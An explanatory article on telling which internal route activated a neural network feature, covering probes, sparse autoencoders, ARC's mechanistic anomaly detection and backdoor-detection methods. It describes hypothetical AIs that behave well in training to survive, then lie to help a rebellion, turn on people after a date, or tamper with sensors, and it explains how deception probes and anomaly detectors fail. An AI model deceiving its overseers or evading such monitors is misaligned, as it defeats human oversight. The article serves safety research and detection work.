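# How to Tell Which Internal Route Activated a Neural Network's Feature

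## What does it mean for one feature to activate by different routes?

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of multipliers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, so nobody designs the program part by part. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such a program works inside. Researchers in this field spend much of their effort looking for features, which are units or directions inside the network whose activity seems to signal something a person can name, such as a dog's head in a photograph or a lie in a chat.

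A feature with a known meaning can serve as a detector. For example, an operator could monitor a language model's "deception" feature and stop the model whenever the feature activates. This detector is unreliable if something other than deception can also activate the feature. A feature's activity results from a chain of causes through earlier parts of the network, called a route, and different routes can produce the same level of activity. To trust the detector, the operator has to know which route activated the feature on a given input.

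### Layers, activations and features

A network's neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. In a typical language model, each word or piece of a word also has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results.

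Early interpretability work looked for meaning in single neurons (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). Some neurons have a clear meaning, but others do not, and some concepts are spread across many neurons. The word "feature" therefore also covers directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature broadly, as a scalar function of the input, meaning one that returns a single number.

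Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of finding directions that mean something. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few ingredients from a long list. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the formula for the rewriting:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ approximates the original activations, b is a constant, and each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned. The z in front of each d is the activation of one feature, which measures how strongly that direction is present in the current input. There are more directions than numbers in the original list, but on any one input almost all the z's are zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the main ways developers keep the z's sparse: they penalise large activations during training, keep only the k largest (k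 is 32 in OpenAI's autoencoders for the language model GPT-2), or set to zero every activation below a threshold learned for that feature.

A transcoder has the same sparse list in the middle as an autoencoder, but it approximates a layer's output from that layer's input. An autoencoder approximately reconstructs the activations it receives, so its features describe a state of the network. Transcoders are convenient for tracing causes because they can stand in for the layer and their features describe a step of the computation.

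A probe is simpler than either. A researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier is linear, it defines a direction, and the probe's score on a new input measures how far the activations point in that direction.

None of these objects is guaranteed to be something the network uses. Hu and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's features are only one of several possible ways to divide up the same activity, and that autoencoders from separate training runs can differ in individual features. A probe can detect information that plays no part in what the network does. For instance, models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

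### Why the activation does not record its cause

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 0.5 and 1. The weighted sum is 4 if the first input is 8 and the second is 0, and also if the first is 0 and the second is 4. Every later part of the network that receives this neuron's activation gets a 4 in both cases. You can't tell from the activation alone which input was large, although you can still inspect the upstream values. A network sums inputs this way at every neuron in every layer, so the same information is lost each time.

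A feature's route is what happened earlier in the network to activate it, which is separate from the effects the feature has later. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies the effects. It starts from two contexts that activate the same feature and measures what happens later in the network when an experimenter changes that feature in each. A feature could have consistent effects and still have many different causes.

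### A circuit with two ways of saying yes

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a small circuit that receives three whole numbers, a, b and c. It computes the larger of a and b, then the larger of b and c, and outputs 1 if the two results are equal and 0 if not. We can treat this output as the feature. Neyman notes that the circuit can output 1 for two reasons, one of them very rare. If each number is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 100, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible inputs, few enough to count.

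Take first the inputs on which b is at least as large as both a and c. Both comparisons then return b, and the output is 1. For a given b there are b possible values of a and b possible values of c, which makes b² combinations. Summing over all b gives

1² + 2² + … + 100² = (100 × 101 × 201) / 6 = 338,350,

or 33.8% of all inputs.

On the remaining inputs at least one of a and c exceeds b. Say it is a. The first comparison returns a, and the second can match it only if c equals a. The same argument holds with a and c swapped, so the output is 1 exactly when a = c and both are greater than b. For a given b there are 100 − b such inputs, and

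99 + 98 + … + 1 + 0 = 4,950,

or 0.5% of all inputs. The two cases cannot overlap, because b is at least as large as the others in one and smaller in the other.

The circuit outputs 1 on 343,300 inputs in total, of which 4,950, or about 1.4%, take the rare route. The typical inputs include 5,050 on which a = c and b is at least as large as both. They count as typical because the output doesn't depend on a and c being equal. It would still be 1 if c were replaced by any other number up to b.

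A share of 1.4% is easy to miss. Someone who studied 50 activating inputs drawn at random would have a 48% chance of seeing no case of the rare route, and would then reasonably conclude that the circuit detects "b is the largest". The same problem arises with features in real networks. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, including one from reading the algorithm off the weights. They still allowed that the neurons might fire for some other stimulus in a "rare secondary case".

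### Unusual inputs, unusual activations, unusual routes

Looking for anything unusual is an unreliable way to find rare routes, because a network can process an unusual input in the usual way and an ordinary input in an unusual way. Four inputs to the circuit illustrate this. In each case, an observer records the two maxima and the final output, and compares everything with ordinary draws from 1 to 100.

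| Input (a, b, c) | The two maxima | Route | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (31, 60, 12) | 60 and 60 | b is largest | nothing |
| (−500, 60, 12) | 60 and 60 | b is largest | the input |
| (3, 5, 2) | 5 and 5 | b is largest | the activations |
| (60, 12, 60) | 60 and 60 | a = c | the route |

The number −500 is far outside anything the observer has seen, but it is the smaller number in its comparison, just as 31 was, so it doesn't affect any later value. The triple (3, 5, 2) is exactly as likely as any other triple in the range, but its maxima are very low for an activating input. Only 65 of the 343,300 activating inputs have a common maximum of 5 or less. The triple (60, 12, 60) is also as likely as any other, and it produces the same recorded values as the first row, but by the rare route. An observer who already knew to check whether a equals c would call that input unusual too,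 but most of the problem is knowing to make that check.

Whether the route shows up in the activations depends on which activations one records. A network built from ReLU neurons could compute the larger of a and b as b + ReLU(a − b), and the larger of b and c as b + ReLU(c − b). Both ReLU terms are zero on the typical route and 48 on (60, 12, 60). An observer could therefore separate the two routes perfectly from the ReLU terms, but not at all from the maxima alone.

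The distinction between an input and how a model processes it is central to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ARC wants to find inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection searches for inputs that look unusual themselves. The essay notes that a model might behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on strange ones.

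### Three reasons why a feature has several routes

Having more than one route is no defect in itself. Much depends on how the feature came to have them.

Some neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues found that one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to some subtle property that cats and cars share. They call such neurons polysemantic, and they think networks form them to save space. If cars and dogs, for example, rarely appear together, the network can store both on the same neurons and tell them apart later. Responding to cars is part of the cat-and-car neuron's normal function, so "cat detector" would be the wrong label for it. A researcher who had used that label could rename the neuron, or use a sparse autoencoder to look for separate cat and car directions.

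Other features rightly combine several kinds of evidence for one concept. InceptionV1 also has a dog-head detector that works for heads at any angle. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both. Left-facing and right-facing heads therefore activate the detector by different routes, and both activations are correct. If the trusted examples happened to show only left-facing dogs, the right-facing route would be atypical but still sound. In 2021, OpenAI described a more abstract case in CLIP, a system that links images and text. CLIP has a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero.

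Detectors are troublesome when they respond to something that merely accompanies their concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls this a spurious correlate, a property that helps predict whether the concept is present, though the concept can be present without it. The paper finds that probes for a concept often classify accurately while relying heavily on such properties. Examples of these detectors include image classifiers that rely on watermarks and "known name" features that misfire on a familiar name about which the model has learned little.

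The most worrying examples come from lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on data that separates truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one set, the model is given the sum 7 + 6 and told to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks obedience will rate the false answer as the honest one. Another set uses earlier examples in the prompt to make false answers more probable than true ones, and a third gives the model a persona who privately believes something false. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests. *Position* (2026), a position paper on deception research, similarly tested existing deception probes and found high rates of false alarms on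 sarcasm, on an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line and on the translation of such a line, none of which involves deceiving anyone.

Both studies measured selected probes inside the model, not the model's answers. Because the experimenters controlled what varied, the results establish what the probes' scores track, but neither study traced the computations that produced those scores.

Of the three kinds of feature, only the detector that a mere companion sets off produces wrong-reason activations, which are activations by an atypical route when the condition the detector should signal does not hold. Whether an activation counts as wrong-reason depends on what people want the detector to signal. For example, CLIP has a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". Both are fair evidence that an image has to do with money, but the string is only a companion if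 the neuron is supposed to signal piggy banks. OpenAI showed that forcing this neuron to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Comparing routes can reveal that a detector activated for the wrong reason only if the detector responded to the right thing on the trusted examples. Suppose truth and obedience always went together in a probe's training data, and the probe learned to detect only obedience. It would then score an obedient falsehood the same way it scored obedient truths, using its typical route even though that route was never the intended one. If a detector may have learned the wrong thing, the remedy is better data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends fitting truth probes on contexts where the model complies and contexts where it deceives, if labelled examples of deception exist.

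### The detection task

We start with a network, a feature in it, and a trusted set of inputs on which the feature is known, or at least assumed, to activate for the intended reason. When a new input activates the feature, the task is to determine whether the feature activated by the typical route.

Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, which concerns the route to the model's final output rather than to a feature. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a defender has a trained network and a trusted set but knows nothing about how the network was trained. The defender must decide whether the output on a test input comes from mechanisms that also operate on the trusted set or from mechanisms absent there. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls an input a mechanistic anomaly if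 the model does well on it for a "different reason" than the one that explains its good average performance. In an example from ARC, a language model is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and it says yes. It may say yes because it takes the first to be true or because it takes the second to be true, and the output is the same either way.

The two problems are formally almost the same. ARC poses the question for a real-valued function of the input, which it thinks of as a model combined with some property of its output. A feature's activation is also a real-valued function of the input, so the same question applies to it. Evidence that a method works on one problem doesn't transfer as easily to the other, because a method that detects unusual causes of an output may not detect unusual causes of a particular feature's activation midway through the network, or vice versa.

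Routes can also differ before the detector receives its input. In another of ARC's examples, a program draws lines and shapes from a string of bits, and a detector fires when there is a square near the centre of the picture. Usually the program has drawn a square, but occasionally four unrelated lines happen to form one. ARC proposes to tell the cases apart using the activations of both the drawing program and the detector. The finished picture alone might not be enough to distinguish them, because the difference arose while the program was drawing it.

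The task is hard for two reasons. First, as Erik observes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a researcher may have untrusted inputs during training but doesn't know which of them are anomalous. Otherwise, the problem would be ordinary supervised classification. Second, there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Erik thinks finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

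Neyman uses the three-number circuit to sketch what a solution would do. An estimator predicts the circuit's output from whatever arguments it receives. Suppose it receives only a proof that the output is 1 whenever b is at least as large as a and c. For (31, 60, 12), it predicts 1. For (60, 12, 60), it predicts something close to 0 because the proof does not cover that case, but the circuit outputs 1. This mismatch signals that the circuit output 1 for a reason the proof does not cover. The proof is easy to write for this circuit, but no one knows how to write the corresponding argument for a large network. Neyman hopes that training could find it alongside the network itself.

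In practice, most methods give each input a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. The usual measure of how well the scores work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. For example, if two anomalous inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what random scores would achieve, and anything below 0.5 means the method tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalous ones.

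The choice of normal inputs can inflate an AUROC. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which tests for anomalies in how a model arrives at its answers, uses models that answer differently depending on whether "Alice" or "Bob" appears in the prompt. The anomaly detector learns what is normal only from Alice's easy questions. The paper then scores the detector on how well it separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. If it had compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones, a detector could have scored well by detecting difficulty, which is a property of the input, not the route.

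A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are. Suppose a detector for the three-number circuit flags 90% of the activations by the rare route and 10% of those by the typical route. Its AUROC is 0.9. Across all 343,300 activating inputs, it would flag 4,455 activations by the rare route and 33,835 by the typical one, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

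## What makes two routes different rather than variants of one?

To compute an AUROC for route detection, we must first decide which activations came by a different route. A short proof settled this for the three-number circuit, but we have no such proof for a trained network. We can count two activations as sharing a route if the same explanation accounts for both, if they respond alike when an experimenter changes the same internal parts, or if they depend on the same weights. These three criteria sometimes disagree, and none determines how finely to divide routes.

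### The same explanation

The criterion of explanation grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. In its 2022 essay, ARC puts a diamond in a vault in front of the cameras. In every situation in the trusted set, the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. On a new input the model again predicts footage of the diamond, and ARC asks whether it does so for the usual reason. The case concerns the model's final output, but the same question arises for a feature that detects diamonds.

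ARC starts by explaining the regularity in the trusted set. Footage of a diamond is a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels that agree across camera angles and from one moment to the next. ARC wants an explanation of why the model predicts this pattern that refers only to the weights and the inputs, rather than to the fact that its developers trained it to match reality. For example, the model might represent cameras as picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so that successive frames match.

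The next step is to check whether this explanation covers the new input. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms has changed. It also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras so that they no longer pick up light from the diamond. ARC thinks it would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement again.

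The explanation "The model predicts a diamond when it expects the cameras to show one" is too general to be useful, because it covers both honest footage and tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a more specific example, a single neuron that represents the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. If this neuron usually leads to predictions of a face, a face predicted while the neuron is inactive must have come about in some other way. The essay calls this example a caricature and says that real beliefs probably don't sit in one neuron. Even here, the neuron only identifies the route to the output. Finding out which route activated the neuron would require explaining its activations in the same way.

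### The same response or the same weights

The other two criteria are easier to apply because they don't require an explanation of why a feature activated. We can try them on the ReLU version of the three-number circuit, in which the two maxima are b + ReLU(a − b) and b + ReLU(c − b).

Suppose an experimenter sets the first ReLU term to zero. Both maxima are still 60 on (31, 60, 12), so the output stays at 1. On (60, 12, 60), the first maximum falls to 12 while the second stays at 60, so the output becomes 0. By this test, the network used different routes for the two inputs. But if the experimenter sets both ReLU terms to zero together, the output stays at 1 on both inputs, so this second test doesn't distinguish the routes.

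Other interventions split the typical route. The inputs (31, 60, 12) and (12, 60, 31) both have b as their largest number, but adding 30 to the first unit's sum just before the ReLU affects them differently. The output changes to 0 on the first input, where a is 29 below b, and stays at 1 on the second, where a is 48 below b. Whether two activations "respond alike" therefore depends on which interventions the experimenter tries.

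Comparing routes by the weights they depend on has a similar weakness. Raising the first ReLU unit's weight on a by 10% breaks the match on (60, 12, 60), because the first maximum becomes 66, but has no effect on (31, 60, 12). Raising the weight that carries b directly into the first maximum by 10% breaks the match on both. The two routes share some weights but not others, so someone has to decide how much sharing makes them variants of one route. Influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect an output through the weights, are one way to score this overlap.

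In larger systems, the criteria can give opposite answers about whether two routes differ. ARC describes a hypothetical model that predicts videos but really aims to increase the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must to survive. After deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. ARC supposes that both behaviours involve the same parts of the model, in which case a test of which parts were in use would miss the change. An explanation might still separate the two behaviours, because in training the answers vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and after deployment they vary with its strategy.

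The opposite happens with InceptionV1's dog-head detector. Its left-facing and right-facing pathways use different weights, and disabling one would mainly affect detection of heads facing that way, so they are two routes by either of those criteria. But "the network detected a dog's head regardless of which way it faced" is a good explanation of both.

### How much the usual reasons cover

ARC states the criterion of explanation in terms of a function f, such as a feature's activation, and a trusted set D. On D, the function varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the deviation

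f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on D.

For example, Neyman's estimator receives only the proof for the circuit's typical route. The circuit outputs 1 on 34.33% of inputs, so E[f] is 0.3433 and any activating input deviates from the mean by 0.6567. On the typical route, the proof covers the whole deviation. Outside the proof, the circuit outputs 1 on only 4,950 of 661,650 inputs, so the best prediction there is about 0.0075. This is well below the mean, so the proof covers none of the deviation on (60, 12, 60).

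For large networks, ARC hopes to replace the proof with a weaker kind of argument, called a heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes how an estimator could use such arguments. By default, the estimator treats two quantities as unrelated and estimates the mean of their product as the product of their means. Given an argument that the quantities are related, it revises that estimate.

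In an example Mark Xu of ARC gave in an interview with Filan (2023), a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time. The argument that one diamond causes both readings corrects the estimate. Nobody has built an estimator that handles such arguments in general. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have and know of no candidate with all six. ARC also sees causal scrubbing, a method that swaps internal values between inputs, as a plausible alternative definition of explanation.

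A regularity can have many reasons, and ARC's proposed test allows for the possibility that a few bad ones may be in the trusted set. In the simplest version, the reasons don't overlap and each accounts for a known share of the regularity. We assume that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share, ε, but we don't know which ones they are. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the regularity is then "plausibly good", since the reasons left out could be the bad ones. The test flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

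### How finely to divide

This test's results depend on how someone has divided up the reasons. The table shows the results for the circuit's 343,300 activating inputs, 4,950 of which take the rare route.

| Description of the routes | ε | Typical activations flagged | Rare activations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route: the two maxima are equal | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Two routes: b is largest, or a = c | 1% | 0 | 0 |
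| Two routes: b is largest, or a = c | 2% | 0 | 4,950 |
| 101 routes: one for each value of b when b is largest, plus a = c | 2% | 187,165 | 4,950 |
| 101 routes: one for each value of b when b is largest, plus a = c | 0.1% | 2,109 | 0 |

With a single route there is nothing to omit, so the test flags nothing. With two routes, the rare one accounts for 1.4% of activations, so a plausibly good set can omit it if ε is 2% but not if ε is 1%. Splitting the typical route into one part for each value of b makes most of those parts small enough to omit too. The part where b is 82, for example, contains 82² = 6,724 activating inputs, just under 2% of the total. With this split, the test flags over half of all typical activations. Lowering ε to 0.1% removes most of these false alarms, but the rare route is then too common to omit, so every remaining alarm is false.

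ARC gives an extreme example in which the diamond appears safe for a billion equally important reasons, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence. If ε is one in a billion, the test can't distinguish any single kind from tampering. ARC suggests making ε smaller, or having the AI propose plans whose reasons for success are distributed more like those in the trusted set. It also wants to limit how explanations can be divided, so that leaving out a part is like dropping a term from a sum rather than picking individual inputs to exclude. Otherwise, an explanation could exclude any single input with almost no loss of fit on the trusted set, and the test could flag that input.

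Routes may not be countable. Xu told Filan that there is probably "no such thing as one mechanism as distinct from other mechanisms", only layers of interacting ones. A heuristic argument need not list separate mechanisms, and the test could be whether some argument explains 99.9% of the variation on the trusted set but not the new input. This test still requires a rule for what an argument may leave out. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that, without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms", people can change what they count as distinct to dismiss a counterexample, such as a test for prime numbers that some composite numbers also pass.

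Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks the date every day and turns on people on day 50. Its developers train it only up to day 40. Described coarsely, the AI does the same thing on day 50 as on every other day: it checks the date and acts accordingly. Xu would describe it more finely, so that the explanation for its good behaviour in training includes the fact that the date check always came out the same way. That fact no longer holds on day 50. But the same rule would flag the first input from 2024 if every training input came from earlier years. Xu would not want to flag a model for adding two larger numbers than it had ever seen if it used the addition algorithm it had learned. Filan doubted that one level of description could get all such cases right. A level coarse enough to count learning a new board game as familiar reasoning might also count as familiar the reasoning of an AI that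 had always been waiting for a chance to take over.

New routes are less of a problem if the inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the trusted set. Xu estimates that after a million trusted examples, flagging everything new should cause on the order of one false alarm per million inputs. People could inspect each alarm and add harmless routes to the trusted set. The approach has problems when the world changes and the inputs no longer come from that distribution.

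### When the new route is harmless

A detector of unusual routes will also flag good responses to unusual circumstances. ARC raised this problem in the appendix to its essay. The diamond can appear safe because no one tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robber, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robberies, both the defence and the tampering are new. A detector that can detect the tampering may well flag the defence just as strongly.

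A former ARC researcher is more pessimistic about this than colleagues were. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault, and the AI guarding it defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but the physical process that protected it is unlike anything in the trusted set. It is hard to see how a boundary could group this case with the ordinary ones and still exclude camera tampering. ARC's researchers agreed that such outlandish events could cause false alarms. The former researcher expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill, but concedes that the disagreement is poorly defined while no one has a working algorithm.

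One response is to compare only part of the causal chain. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be in the vault for any reason. The comparison would then start from the diamond and ignore the plan that kept it there. In Filan's example, the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. Although the chess is new, the diamond still shows up on camera in the normal way. Filan pointed out that someone would have to find the relevant part of the chain inside a network that nobody had built in parts, which may be as hard as identifying the network's mechanisms.

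### Two sensors and half-finished tampering

ARC proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, to locate "the diamond is safe" in the causal chain. In the trusted set, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the same diamond. They agree for the same reason after a successful defence. Tampering makes each sensor separately give the reading a safe diamond would produce, so a safe diamond is not the common cause of the readings.

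Xu's version has two sensors and five levers, each costing a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond and the fifth does the same to the other, so faking both readings costs two dollars and building the wall costs three. ARC's modified test searches for a partial explanation that covers nearly all cases in the trusted set where the sensors agree, and also covers each sensor's reading on the new input separately. It then checks whether that explanation must also cover the two readings together.

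If the AI builds the wall, an explanation of the trusted set must also cover the sensors' agreement here. Each reading depends on the wall having kept the diamond in place, and the trusted set already requires the explanation to include the link from a diamond to agreement between the sensors. If the AI flips the last two levers, each reading has its own cause. Simultaneous faults were so rare in the trusted set that the explanation can leave out their combined effect. It then fails to account for the agreement, so the test flags the plan.

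The difference is easier to see when only part of each plan is carried out. If the tampering stops after the fourth lever, one sensor shows a diamond and the other doesn't. If the defence stops after two of the wall's three levers, there is no wall, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors show that it is gone. Applying this to a feature inside a network would require a second feature that responds to the same condition by other means.

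The former ARC researcher thinks the idea is clever but doubts that it solves the problem. An AI could hire people to tamper with both sensors. All the tampering would then depend on the hiring, so keeping or removing that step would allow either all of it or none, and wouldn't expose the trick. ARC would have to remove only part of the explanation, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera, and it has never worked out how. It is also unclear what should happen when the removed part is a fact that an honest defence relies on, such as the strength of gravity. Filan worried that the AI's desire for both sensors to report a diamond could itself count as their common cause. Xu replied that an explanation has to include the particular steps that affected each sensor, but called this part of the theory confusing.

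The test can also flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with the cameras, and the AI protects both the diamond and every camera. If the AI took only half of its actions, the robber would reach some cameras but not others, and the pictures would disagree. According to the former researcher, ARC recognises this weakness and has no solution. Checking every partial plan would also be slow, because a plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion subsets, though the researcher expects that a smarter search could avoid most of that work.

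### ARC's later view

In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still described mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC's most promising approach to telling mechanisms apart. The following year, ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs.

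By June 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection had become an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an undated post in circulation by then, Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope for this method into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. The work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well. Winer is giving a personal view, not ARC's, and is discussing the method as applied to a model's final output. Applying it to an internal feature would require the same mathematical definition, which is still missing.

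Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, and not only on the observations (Christiano, 2026, *Returning to ARC*). ARC has done little recent work on this because Christiano thinks the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all. By its own standard, ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks.

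## Can the pattern of activations show which route was taken?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a route, so most practical methods look at activations other than the feature's own. The network computes thousands of these on each input, and they may differ when the route differs, as the ReLU terms did in the three-number circuit. A researcher who records enough of them can look for inputs with unusual activations without knowing what any of the numbers mean.

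Occasionally the feature's own value hints at which route activated it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compared how strongly single neurons in language models activate for different concepts. The ranges of values overlapped completely for some neurons and were clearly separate for others. Where the ranges overlap, only the other activations can help identify the route.

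### Clustering inputs that share a label

The first methods of this kind came from research on backdoors. An attacker adds mislabelled examples that contain a trigger to the training data, and the network learns to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger is present. In an example from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign and the chosen label is "speed limit". The network then gives that label to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with stickers, for different reasons. Chen and colleagues separate the two groups in five steps:

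1. Train the network on the suspect data, run every training example through it, and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
2. Group the examples by the label the network gives them.
3. Reduce each example's activations to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions of variation. Distances are more informative with 10 numbers than with thousands.
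4. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that examples lie close to their nearest centre. Here k is 2.
5. Examine the clusters to decide whether either one contains the attacker's examples.

On handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images was only 58.6% accurate, which is worse than labeling every image clean. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. All these results concern the network's final output, not an internal feature.

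The fifth step is necessary because k-means finds two clusters in any data, poisoned or not. One check compares the sizes of the clusters. The poisoned examples formed a small cluster of their own, while clean classes usually split more evenly, although two of them split 70 to 30. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 whether or not it was poisoned.

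The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one cluster and see how the new network classified the removed examples. It assigned most poisoned examples to their original class and most clean examples to the class they were already labeled with. This check is hard to apply to an internal feature, because the retrained network may not have the same feature.

Silhouette scores were less useful in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studied backdoors in networks that nobody had poisoned. Sets of clean images often scored as high as sets that included backdoor images, and many of the highest scores came from clean sets.

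### Looking for one direction of extra variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. If a few examples in a group have a different average from the rest, they stretch the group along the line between the two averages. The method finds v, the direction in which the activations for one label vary most, and scores each example x by how far it lies along that direction:

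score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

Here h(x) is the list of activations on x, and h̄ is its average over all examples with that label. The user removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a backdoor defence, uses the same projection without squaring it.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two averages are far enough apart. Suppose the poisoned examples make up a share ε of the group, and neither part has a variance above σ² in any direction. A distance of at least

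σ × √(6/ε)

between the averages is then sufficient. For ε = 5%, this is about 11σ. For 1.4%, the share of the rare route in the three-number circuit, it is over 20σ. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but the guarantee becomes harder to meet as the route becomes rarer.

In tests on small photographs, Tran and colleagues added as few as 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones for one label. In many runs they removed all the poisoned images. In the worst of their main results, 57 of the 250 remained, but the network in that run had learned the backdoor poorly, and the trigger worked on only 74% of test images. These results are also about the network's final output.

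Both methods need a batch that contains several suspicious examples, since a single input can't form a cluster or noticeably stretch the data. An operator who wants to check one activation of a "deception" feature in real time has to compare that input with a trusted set.

### Measuring distance from the trusted set

The standard comparison is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations h are from the trusted average μ, relative to how much they usually vary:

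D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies on the trusted set and how the activations vary together. For example, two independent activations might average 0 on the trusted set, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The point (2, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance from the mean of 2/1 = 2, and the point (0, 0.5) has a distance of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Their ordinary distances are 2 and 0.5, which would rank them in the opposite order.

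Σ has no inverse if some activations never vary on the trusted set, or if there are fewer trusted examples than activations. One remedy is to keep only the directions that vary most, which Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also tried in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. But this can discard evidence of the rare route. If we kept only the first axis in the example above, the point (0, 0.5) would have a distance of 0. In the three-number circuit, both ReLU terms are always zero on the typical route, so a detector that ignores activations that don't vary would miss the numbers that reveal the rare route.

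Mahalanobis distance also works poorly when the trusted examples form several groups. Suppose a dog-head detector's trusted inputs form two tight clusters on one axis, with left-facing heads around −10 and right-facing heads around 10. Their average is 0, so an input at 0 gets the lowest possible distance even though it resembles no trusted input.

The local outlier factor avoids this problem by dividing the typical density of trusted examples around the input's nearest neighbours by the density around the input itself. A value near 1 means the input is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours. The input at 0 is about 10 away from its nearest neighbours. If those neighbours are about 0.5 away from their own nearest neighbours, the input's local outlier factor is about 20.

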